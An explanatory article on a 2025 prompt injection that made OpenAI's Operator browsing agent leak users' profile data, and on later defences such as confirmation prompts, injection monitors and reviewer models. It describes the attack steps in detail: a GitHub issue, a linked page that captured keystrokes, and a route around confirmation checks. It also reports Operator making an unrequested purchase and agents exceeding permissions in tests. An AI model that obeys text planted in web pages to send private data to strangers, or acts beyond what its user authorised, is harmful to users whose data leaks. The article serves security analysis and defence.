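# The 2025 prompt injection that made OpenAI's Operator agent leak personal data

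## What Operator was and how a web page could give it orders

In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a public web page could make Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, go to a website where its user was signed in, read private details there and type them into a page he controlled. He described the attack in *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, about three weeks after reporting it to OpenAI. *ChatGPT Operator*, a short note of 17 February by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), classed the attack as data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

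### A browser on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview", a product on public trial. A user typed a request in ordinary language, such as to order groceries or book a restaurant table, and Operator worked through it in a web browser. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Pro cost $200 a month, and Rehberger paid for one month to run his tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI had opened Operator to Pro subscribers in Britain, Canada, India, Japan and several other countries by 21 February, and in much of Europe on 13 March.

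Operator ran on a model called the Computer-Using Agent, which combined the image understanding of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main ChatGPT model, with further training. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, describes two stages of this training. In supervised learning, the model imitated worked examples and learned to read a screen and click accurately. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks and training strengthened whatever succeeded, which taught it to plan and recover from errors.

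OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model as running in a loop. The system took a screenshot of the browser and added it to the model's context, the material from which a model produces its next output. The model then reasoned in writing about the next step, using the current and earlier screenshots and its previous actions. It issued a click, a scroll or some keystrokes, which a virtual machine carried out, and the system took another screenshot. The loop ended when the model judged the task complete or needed input from the user.

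This design meant that Operator needed no special connection to a website. It could use nearly anything that a person could use with a mouse and keyboard, and it was fairly good at short errands. OpenAI reported 87% success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites such as Amazon and GitHub. On OSWorld, which tests control of a whole operating system, it completed 38.1% of tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. It also had trouble copying random-looking strings such as API keys, the long codes that programs use as passwords, because it almost always read them off the screen and retyped them. Names, street addresses and e-mail addresses were presumably easier to copy from one page to another.

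The browser ran on OpenAI's machines. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, contrasted this with Claude Computer Use, an earlier Anthropic agent that users had to run on their own hardware. A remote browser starts out logged in to none of the user's accounts, which protected new users, but many useful errands require an account. When Operator reached a login page, it asked the user to take control of the remote browser. OpenAI says that it captured no screenshots of what the user typed there, so the model never saw the password.

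When a user logs in, a website usually stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. As long as the cookie is valid, the site treats that browser as the logged-in user. Operator kept cookies from one Operator session to the next by default. If someone signed in to a travel site on Monday to book a hotel, then asked Operator on Thursday to look at an unrelated page, Operator would still be logged in to the travel account.

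Users could delete all browsing data and sign out everywhere with one click. Willison thought this step was easy to forget, and on launch day he had already advised starting a fresh session for every task. Rehberger raised a separate concern that, because sessions ran on OpenAI's servers, its staff could technically access the cookies and anything the user entered. His attack relied instead on the agent having access, while it worked on a task, to many more accounts than the task required.

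### Prompt injection and its neighbours

Operator's context held both the user's request and a screenshot of a web page written by a stranger. Nothing in a screenshot reliably distinguishes text to read from commands to carry out, and language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Operating Operator*, a talk on the security bugs he had found in the agent, Jun Kokatsu (2025) identified the page's address and the screenshot as the two main inputs an attacker could control.

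Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the system do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for Operator's successor, gives an example. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it consult a calendar and recent e-mails. On a web page, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail account and send it to a hostile site. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, only post the comment and wait for an agent with access to the right accounts to read it.

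Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them, partly because both work through cleverly chosen words. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. The two call for nearly opposite defences, since a model resists a jailbreak by refusing the user and an injection by following the user's instructions rather than the page's.

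Prompt injection more closely resembles phishing, in which a message tricks a person into handing over a password or a payment. OpenAI has since compared prompt injection to "ever-evolving online scams", as TechInformed reported, and has said that defences will need continual strengthening. The comparison is fair but limited, because prompt injection targets the software. The user may never see the injected text, so being able to spot a fake bank e-mail offers little protection.

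Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, such as an e-mail to the wrong recipient. These errors involved no attacker, and an e-mail sent by mistake reaches someone more or less at random. An attacker picks the recipient and can keep rewording the injected text until it works. A low error rate on normal tasks is therefore weak evidence of safety against injection.

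OpenAI sorts the risks by which party might be "misaligned". The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be adversarial. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests, which it did in 97% of cases on an internal test of illicit tasks and purchases. Two other safeguards were chiefly defences against mistakes. Confirmation prompts paused the agent for the user's approval, and watch mode stopped work on sensitive sites when the user looked away. To defend against hostile websites, OpenAI added a second model that checked the screen for suspected prompt injections.

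OpenAI did not follow the three-way division very strictly. The system card introduces prompt injection as the last category of model mistakes, and the announcement of the Computer-Using Agent also lists attacks by websites under mistakes. There is a case for this, since a better model would have ignored the planted text, but calling an attack a mistake draws attention away from the attacker. Rehberger welcomed the division, which matched one he had used in his talks, but he objected to the word "misaligned" because he thought it made real attacks sound less severe. He has a point, especially about websites, since a page written to steal an address is doing what its author intended.

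### When the user wants the page obeyed

Suppose a user asks Operator to return a pair of shoes by following the steps on the shop's returns page: enter the order number, choose a reason, and print a label. These instructions come from a third party, but the user wants Operator to carry out all of them. If Operator had to ignore instructions on web pages, it couldn't do this task. Whether text is an injection therefore depends on whether the resulting action falls within what the user asked for, not on where the text appears or whether it is phrased as a command.

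The user has given the page some authority, but only for returning the shoes. If a step requires an order number that is in a confirmation e-mail, looking it up is probably within that authority. No return requires the home address stored in the user's account with a different shop. An agent that enters it because the page says to has fallen to a prompt injection, even though the user said to follow the steps. A request for a mobile number "for delivery updates" falls between these cases. The definition doesn't settle it and a human assistant would not be sure either, so the agent should ask the user.

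Operator did ask the user before acting in one example that OpenAI published. The user had told it to check e-mail, and the inbox held a message that was titled as instructions for Operator and directed the agent to a survey. Operator described the message as coming from the user and asked whether to go ahead. A title is poor evidence of who wrote a message, but asking let the user decide, and the user would know whether they had written it.

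Kokatsu found a harder version of the problem. Ordinary browsing involves small chores that users don't request, such as dismissing a subscription offer, answering a cookie notice, or solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs). An agent has to do these chores to reach the news article a user wants to read. Kokatsu built pages on which such a chore seemed necessary to the task but disclosed private data when the agent did it. This is still prompt injection, because the user never asked for the disclosure. But a check that covers only a step's relevance to the task would miss it, because the harmful step looks relevant.

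Operator can also stop over harmless text. Willison shared a screenshot from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in which Operator had halted on a meme-making site. It had stopped over a sentence that resembled an instruction to an AI system but was the caption the user had chosen for the meme.

The definition leaves unclear whether a prompt injection has to be deliberate. If the shop's returns page is merely out of date and leads the agent to cancel the wrong order, the system card's definition might well cover the case, since it refers to "untrusted instructions" that the model mistakenly follows. OpenAI's later definition would exclude it, because there the agent follows the attacker's intent instead of the user's. The later definition is more useful for security because attackers, unlike outdated pages, adapt when defences improve.

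### The same-origin policy

Web browsers dealt with hostile pages long before AI agents existed, and one of their main protections is the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly a website's address, made up of the protocol, host name and port number. The policy stops code from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. Suppose a person has webmail open in one tab and a malicious page in the next. The browser holds the webmail cookie, so without the policy, a script on the malicious page could request the inbox as that user and read the response. The browser blocks the read by a fixed rule, no matter what the page contains or how persuasive its wording is.

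The same-origin policy restricts code, but not the user, who can read one tab and type what they see into another. Operator did the same when it took in an account page as a screenshot, kept the contents in its context and typed them elsewhere. Kokatsu states that the policy did not restrict Operator, and gives an example within a single page. A site can display a frame from another site without being able to read it, but a screenshot shows the agent the contents of both.

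No code breaks the rule during such a transfer. The account site sends a page to a browser with a valid session, and the attacker's page reads only the text typed into its own text box, as any page may. Rehberger made clear that his demonstration revealed no vulnerability in the sites whose data leaked, so their owners had no bug to fix. The old arrangement relied on a person knowing why they were copying something from one site to another. With Operator, a model made that judgement, and a stranger's text could steer the model.

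### What replaced Operator

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, its reasoning model. In July it moved the browsing functions into ChatGPT agent, and at the end of August it closed Operator. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on personal agents that each have their own computer. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December a dot has been able to log in with a user's saved passwords, once the user approves, and stay signed in until the session expires.

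## How the February 2025 demonstration worked

In his Embrace The Red post, Rehberger writes that Operator followed links very readily. He also found that it tended to ask for approval before submitting a form, but hardly ever when it was only typing. He therefore built an attack that needed only links and typing.

### From a GitHub issue to a text box

The simplest version took an e-mail address from Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Members can store an e-mail address in their profile without showing it to other members. Rehberger used a demonstration account, and Operator's browser was already logged in to it.

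Rehberger put the instructions in a GitHub issue. GitHub is a site where programmers keep and discuss code, and an issue is an entry on a project's page that reports a bug or asks for a change. Strangers can open issues on most public projects, and Rehberger expected developers to hand more and more of them to AI agents. The text of his issue, all of it visible on the page, presented the theft as a small programming task involving the user's Hacker News address and recommended a linked tool for the job.

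In his first tests, Rehberger pasted only the issue's URL into Operator. Operator opened the issue, read it and clicked the link, which led to a page on a server that Rehberger controlled. The page contained a text box and was disguised as a tool for joining pieces of text. In some runs, Operator first tested the box with a message. It then went back to the issue, opened the Hacker News account page and read the email address there. It returned to the linked page and entered the email address in the box, and Rehberger's server received it.

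The attack also worked when he asked Operator to investigate the issue, although he notes that success depended on how the user worded the request. When the user supplied only a web address, the agent's only task was the one the attacker had written. A request to investigate does give the agent a task, but that task involves reading the issue and perhaps checking the reported bug, and hardly extends to giving the user's private address to a stranger's website.

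In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger (2026) compared the attack to social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. The agent found what looked like a helpful tip and reasoned its way into using it.

### No form was ever submitted

Rehberger's page sent text to his server as Operator entered it, without waiting for anyone to press "Submit". It could do this because a web page can run code every time the contents of a text box change, which is how search sites suggest queries while a person is still typing. Many accounts of the attack mention a form, and Rehberger calls his page a "data leakage form" at one point. The word is misleading if it suggests a button, since the data in an ordinary form stays in the browser until someone submits it.

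Rehberger later called the page a basic keylogger, a program that records every key someone presses. The label fits, except that keyloggers usually run on the victim's computer and record whatever the victim types anywhere, while this page received only what was entered in its own box. It could not read the address from Hacker News, so the agent had to enter it in the box.

Sending each keystroke also removed the chance to intervene between typing and submission. A user who sees a private address in an unsent form can normally stop the agent, but here the attacker already had the whole address by the time it appeared on the screen. Rehberger observed that Operator's safeguards usually appeared just before a dangerous action, which on this page was the typing itself.

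### Hostile text, private data and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published four months after the demonstration, Willison (2025) named three things that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a means of sending data out. In the Hacker News case, the GitHub issue was the untrusted content, the e-mail address in the profile was the private data, and the text box was the means of sending it out.

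The leak required all of these conditions. If Operator had started from a fresh browser session, for example, it would have been just as vulnerable to the instructions, but it would have found no private profile to read, and the attacker would not have obtained the address.

Willison gave the example of GitHub's official connector for AI models, which supplied all three parts by itself. It could read public issues, open private code, and publish proposed changes. A general web browser does the same on a larger scale, because nearly any page can carry hostile text and many pages accept typed input.

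This makes the usual fix harder. Willison listed Operator among fourteen examples of such leaks since April 2023, and wrote that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data escaped. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot Chat, for instance, could leak data through the web addresses of images it displayed. Willison reported in 2024 that GitHub had stopped it from showing images from untrusted sites. This barely reduced Copilot Chat's usefulness, but OpenAI could not simply stop Operator from typing into websites, because that was its whole purpose.

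### Other sites, and what failed

Rehberger repeated the attack on Booking.com, The Guardian's website and a few others, and reports that it worked on all of them. He targeted the e-mail addresses, home addresses and phone numbers in users' profiles. From Booking.com, Operator leaked details including an address and a phone number. He didn't report taking passwords or card numbers.

None of these sites had a bug to fix, but Rehberger wondered whether they should be able to keep even legitimate AI agents away from sensitive pages. A browser identifies itself to each site in a short line of text called the User-Agent, and he suggested that AI agents might be identified there. A site could then refuse to show its settings page to an agent, but this would also block users who had sent the agent there on purpose.

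He had less success getting Operator to change information on a site. When the injected text directed it to click an "Update" button, Operator generally stopped and asked the user in the chat. However, the first time he tried to make it change the status message on his GitHub profile, it did so without asking. He could never repeat this. In a later attempt, Operator opened the status page and typed the attacker's text, then asked for confirmation before clicking the button to save it.

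In that later attempt, the injection had already succeeded. Operator was on a page the user had not asked for, with a stranger's words in the box, and only the confirmation prompt prevented the change. The single success may have been chance, since the model does not behave identically every time, or OpenAI may have changed something between the two attempts.

### Disclosure and repair

Rehberger writes that he sent OpenAI the details and videos of the Booking.com and Guardian attacks about three weeks before publishing. Willison linked to the Embrace The Red post on 17 February, so the report must have reached OpenAI in late January, within days of Operator's release. The demonstrations kept working "quite reliably" until about a week before publication, so the attack remained usable for roughly two weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

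The attack then seemed to stop working. OpenAI did not tell the public what it had changed. In February 2026, Rehberger wrote that the company had fixed the weakness "within weeks" but that the nature of the fix was still unclear. OpenAI might have retrained the model, taught the prompt injection monitor to recognise the attack, or restricted what Operator could type and where. Some of these fixes would hold up much better than others against a reworded attack, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one version of the attack. Rehberger thought that more bypasses very likely existed.

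Some of his tests had set off the monitor, so he waited a few days and tried again. The retries often worked at first, and he concluded that the monitor had not yet adapted to the attack. But he says he had also been refining the injected text in the meantime. A monitor that had adapted a little might still have missed the improved version, so the retries are only weak evidence that it had not adapted at all.

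OpenAI appears never to have responded publicly to the demonstration. Neither the Embrace The Red post nor Cybersecurity News's coverage of it includes a comment from the company. OpenAI has since discussed prompt injection at length, mostly in connection with its later Atlas browser. In an October 2025 statement that Willison quoted, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had prioritized systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. A quick block would fit what happened to Rehberger's demonstrations, but nothing directly connects the two.

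### How much the demonstration proves

The post establishes that the leak was possible, since one good example is enough to show that and Rehberger had several. He ran the attack on real websites, against the product OpenAI was selling, and published screenshots and a video of the whole sequence.

Rehberger's post doesn't report how many times he tried the exploit or how often it succeeded. He writes that the demonstrations sometimes worked on the first try and that prompt injections are not completely reliable, and he calls his examples representative but not comprehensive. Cybersecurity News wrote that the exploit "worked seamlessly" across multiple websites, which is a stronger claim than Rehberger made.

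Even a success rate for the injection would have measured only part of the risk to users. A user could lose an e-mail address this way only if they sent Operator to the attacker's page, the browser was logged in to the site the attacker had named, and the injection worked. Rehberger played both attacker and user, so he arranged the first two conditions himself. Operator was also open only to Pro subscribers at the time. The chance that a given user would fall victim in February 2025 was therefore probably small, although it would grow as more people used such agents and left more accounts logged in.

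Other researchers also hijacked Operator. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of web-browsing agents, describes attacks in which text on a test website made Operator visit an outside site, give a false summary, or post a comment when it was supposed to be summarising. In the comment attack, Operator showed no warning of a possible injection. These attacks did not steal private data, so they support Rehberger's finding that a page could take control of the agent more than his finding that it could make the agent leak personal data.

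No one seems to have reported a real victim of the Operator leak. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page lists only one reported harm, which involved no attacker. On 7 February 2025, while Rehberger's demonstrations still worked, Operator reportedly bought $31.43 worth of groceries for the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who had asked only for a price comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that failure and promised better safeguards.

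Fowler could see the charge, but someone whose e-mail address had leaked through a text box would have had much less to notice, since nothing in the account would have changed and the site would have recorded an ordinary visit by a logged-in user. The lack of reported victims is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This lack of reports also extends well beyond Operator. In December 2025, Willison noted that there had been no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would care without one. He was discussing an essay in which Rehberger warned companies not to mistake a lack of successful attacks for strong security.

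In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed about 12,000 injections on some 9,700 pages. Cases from two other sources brought the total to 15,300. Most of the injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, promote someone's reputation, keep AI systems from using a site's content, or expose automated visitors. Stealing private data was not among the main purposes.

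The survey is only partly reassuring about February 2025. Khodayari and colleagues found candidate injections by searching for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Their search would probably have missed Rehberger's issue, which was written like an ordinary programming chore. Much of what they did find could not have affected Operator, because about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page's code that a browser doesn't display, and Operator worked from screenshots. Only 220 of the injections in the crawl came from comments and similar posts by a site's users, the route most like a stranger's GitHub issue.

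## Which actions the agent had to ask about

Rehberger's attack got past Operator's main protection against harmful errors, which was to stop and ask the user. Asking before every click would have made Operator slower than doing the errand by hand, so OpenAI chose which actions needed approval based on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. For example, OpenAI let Operator search for shoes freely but trained it to ask before buying them, because it could order the wrong pair.

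According to OpenAI's system card, Operator needed approval for actions that "affect the state of the world", such as making a purchase or sending an e-mail. For example, when a user told it to delete every message under a Gmail label, it selected the messages and then asked whether to go ahead. OpenAI ruled out a few riskier tasks altogether, including banking transactions and stock trades.

### What the user saw

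Rehberger's Embrace The Red post describes three ways Operator involved the user. One was watch mode, in which Operator asked the user to monitor it on sites such as e-mail services and paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Rehberger saw this request on GitHub and Outlook. He guessed that personal data on the screen triggered it, rather than a fixed list of sites.

Watch mode made sure that someone was present, but that person still had to recognise a problem in time. In the Hacker News attack, they had to step in before Operator typed the address.

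Operator could also ask the user in the chat to accept or reject a specific action, as it did before saving the GitHub status.

The most intrusive form was a full-screen pause, which typically appeared when Operator moved between websites during a complex request. The user could keep the task paused or resume it. The pause screen sometimes took 20 seconds or more to appear, and Rehberger suspected that other checks were running during the delay. The screen probably came from the prompt injection monitor, because it closely resembles the monitor's warning in the system card.

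The most detailed version of this screen showed what Operator was about to do and why it had stopped. Usually, users saw only a warning that websites might contain instructions that conflicted with their own, with no indication of which site or text was involved. A user who had asked for the task and saw nothing obviously wrong would have had little reason not to resume.

### What the 92% measured

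Confirmations mainly guarded against Operator's own mistakes. Operator made 13 errors in OpenAI's 100 trial tasks. The five worst were the misdirected e-mail, two bulk removals of e-mail labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong food order. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for approval in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90% reduction, but it is roughly what one would expect if users caught every error that Operator asked them about.

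With a recall of 92%, Operator failed to ask in about one of every twelve cases where it should have. It also failed to ask in real use, when it bought Fowler's groceries and once when it set Rehberger's GitHub status. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, recall on the same test rose to 94%, and OpenAI reported that the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test.

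Both figures measure how well Operator followed the rule, not whether OpenAI had chosen the right actions for it to ask about. If typing into a text box was not one of the 20 categories, Operator could have scored 100% and still given away the address.

### The last step of a task

Rehberger had also extracted Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the relevant passages. OpenAI told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, messages and changes to data. It told Operator not to ask before adding items to a cart "or other intermediate steps".

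Typing is usually an intermediate step, which probably explains why it hardly ever set off a confirmation. On an ordinary form, it is early enough for the agent to ask just before it clicks the button, but Rehberger's page had no final step to ask about. The explanation is an inference, because Rehberger doesn't link the leak to this passage of the prompt and OpenAI has not publicly explained the failure.

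OpenAI also told Operator to ignore instructions on the screen, and to confirm with the user before following any from an e-mail or website. This rule should have stopped the attack earlier, because it required Operator to ask before using the tool that the GitHub issue recommended, but Operator didn't follow it.

That rule would have been hard to apply strictly. "Ignore" and "confirm before following" are different commands, and neither suits an errand like the shoe return, where the user wants the agent to follow the page's instructions.

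### When typing is sending

Suppose a user asks Operator to find a hotel in Lisbon, and the travel site suggests destinations as Operator types. The site receives "Lis" before Operator presses anything. Asking permission would be pointless, since the user wanted the site to know the destination. Rehberger's text box works in much the same way. The two cases differ in where the text came from and whether the user would want the site to have it.

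Rehberger notes that some modern apps save changes automatically, without an "Update" button. Changing data was on OpenAI's list, so Operator should have asked before the first keystroke in such a form. But at that point, a screenshot of the form may look exactly like one of a form with a save button further down.

OpenAI could have closed this gap by making Operator ask permission before typing anything, but users would soon have learned to approve the requests without looking, because nearly all of them would be pointless. A hotel booking alone might produce requests to enter the destination, the dates, and the guest's name, e-mail address and phone number.

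Coding agents give some idea of how disruptive approval requests can be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. According to the paper, people responded to such interruptions by turning off the restrictions, writing very broad standing permissions, or approving commands they didn't fully understand. Some had allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

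*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same pattern in 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval requests didn't make the effects clear. According to the paper, some users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

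### How well people judge a request

Even a user who reads every request may approve one they should reject. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

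With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Adding the exact details of the action lowered unsafe approvals to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log lowered them to 32.5%. Unsafe approvals were lowest, at 24.2%, with an interface that connected the earlier steps to the proposed action and stated their combined effect.

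The median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33.2 with the best interface, and participants rated the work as much more demanding. Each interface had only 20 participants, and the best one's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. The drop from 55% is larger, but participants still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also had nothing to do except judge requests, and people who use an agent to save time would probably look less closely.

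Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the likely consequences. They advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

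To prevent the Hacker News leak with a useful question, Operator would have had to tell the user that it was about to give their private e-mail address to an unfamiliar website. Asking only for permission to type in a box would have been accurate but almost useless. To ask the more useful question, a system has to track where information came from and where it is going.

### From clicks to information

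In May 2025 OpenAI still relied on the agent asking for confirmation before final actions, and said that these confirmations dealt with most of the risk of the model "inadvertently" giving away private data. Its evidence on leakage was a manual review of nine scenarios, from which it concluded that the remaining risk was low. That is a small sample, and an accidental disclosure differs from one that an attacker has arranged to happen without a final action, and so without a confirmation.

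OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check with a different trigger, called Safe Url. It checks whether information the assistant learned in a conversation would go to a third party, regardless of whether the action looks like the end of a task. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

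The detailed test concerns web addresses, which can contain data as well as a destination. An attacker may try to make an agent open an address containing the user's private details. The attacker's server then records the address, including those details, even if the page never appears on the user's screen.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the agent can open a link automatically if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. OpenAI checks the exact address, rather than allowing all well-known sites, because many of those sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. The crawler, a program that collects web pages for an index, has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the agent has to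 try another site or the user gets a warning.

The check is older than these explanations. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger dates its first version in ChatGPT to December 2023, more than a year before Operator, and a stronger version to about August 2025. He calls the stronger version a significant improvement but notes that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of public addresses.

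The address test would have done little to prevent the Hacker News leak. The link to Rehberger's page contained nothing private, and Operator leaked the e-mail address later, by typing it. If the crawler had already found the link in the public GitHub issue, Operator could have opened it without a warning. Otherwise, the user might have seen a warning about the link, but before Operator had fetched the e-mail address.

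OpenAI's guarantee covers only leaks "through the URL itself". According to the later post, Safe Url also applies to navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool for longer investigations. Neither post mentions text typed into a page that is already open. Safe Url's stated purpose would cover such text, but OpenAI's documents don't show that Safe Url checks it.

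Extending the confirmation requirement to typing would also bring back the problem of too many questions. An agent that books a hotel has to send the guest's name and phone number to a third party. A check triggered whenever the agent sent out information it had learned would stop every booking, so the check would also have to depend on whether the user wanted that particular site to have the information.

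### What a confirmation policy added in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly compares agents with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when to stop for approval. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, including e-mail, messaging and web browsing, and counted unintended outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model.

| Model and setup | Unauthorised transactions | Data exfiltration |
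|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the policy | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the policy | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For Astra, the policy prevented some unauthorised transactions but made no real difference to data exfiltration. The rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is probably too small a change to mean anything. OpenAI doesn't analyse the remaining cases, but the reason may be that a disclosure is harder to recognise than a purchase because it can happen in the course of ordinary work. An instruction to ask first won't help if the model doesn't detect that it is disclosing something.

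That explanation doesn't fully fit Sol, because the policy cut its exfiltration rate by more than a third. Confirmation rules can evidently prevent some leaks. But Astra leaked less often without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of the improvement between the two models came from something other than the rule.

These tasks, which OpenAI calls "intentionally adversarial", were difficult because they involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. None was a prompt injection attack, so the results show how well an agent judges what its user has allowed when no attacker is trying to mislead it.

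### A second model as reviewer

A confirmation policy depends on the acting model to detect when it should stop. For dots, which run on Astra, OpenAI added another model to check proposed actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists this check alongside Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences.

The reviewer is a version of Auto-review, which OpenAI first released for Codex. In the sample of 10,000 Codex actions, it examined the 720 that would have interrupted a person and approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the seven rejected actions and asked the user about the other three, and a user is much more likely to pay attention to three questions than to 720.

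Like confirmations, reviews depend heavily on what triggers them. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, a browser's first access to a new website or domain triggers a review, but routine actions within the agent's existing permissions do not. Under that rule, the reviewer would have examined Operator's first visit to Rehberger's page. If it had approved the visit, the typing that followed might have counted as routine.

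To test the version for dots, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and had Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a user's message that had given permission. OpenAI made 30 cases in each category, including data disclosure, spending and unauthorised communication. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer rejected them, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

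The reviewer generally did well, but somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. OpenAI had deliberately made many of the cases borderline and didn't expect a perfect score. With 30 cases in a category, one miss also lowers recall by more than three percentage points.

An agent that works through one errand after another will probably often face unclear permissions. In another test, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks and often changed what they were allowed to do without explicitly telling them. The dots exceeded their permissions in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of those with ten. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI found no severe ones.

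Trębacz and colleagues reported that the Codex reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections involving stolen secrets, uploads to outside servers or hostile code. People and automated attackers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes, but the researchers did not expect this kind of system to provide "deterministic guarantees".

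## Whether better detection and training make the agent safe with private accounts

The main argument against giving browsing agents access to private accounts is that a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed. The agent reads text written by strangers, and no known method always separates that text from the user's orders. A reviewer that catches 99.3% of injections still misses some, and an attacker can keep trying. Because the agent can also read private data and send it elsewhere, a successful injection can leak that data. On this view, users should keep sensitive accounts out of the agent's reach.

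Willison makes one version of the argument, concluding that users should avoid the "lethal trifecta" altogether. He is unimpressed by filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. Rehberger argues more from experience. He still expected further bypasses after OpenAI had stopped his attack.

A browsing agent has to read text written by strangers. People disagree about how reliable training and detection can become, and about whether software can limit the damage when they fail.

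### Operator's own figures

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios and found the model susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards. Changing only its prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. The o3 version of May 2025 was susceptible in 20%, but with so few scenarios, the difference from 23% is about one case.

Every scenario had worked against some earlier version of the model, so these figures aren't estimates of how often an attack on the open web would succeed. They probably overstate the danger from crude attacks and may understate the danger from someone like Rehberger, who could practise on the finished product. OpenAI reviewed the final model's failures by hand and found only one truly concerning, and the prompt injection monitor caught that one.

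OpenAI called this monitor the "primary layer of defense" and tested it on 77 injections from sessions in which testers had attacked Operator. It caught all but one, a recall of 99%, and the one it missed was a borderline case that didn't work on Operator. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were real, was 90%.

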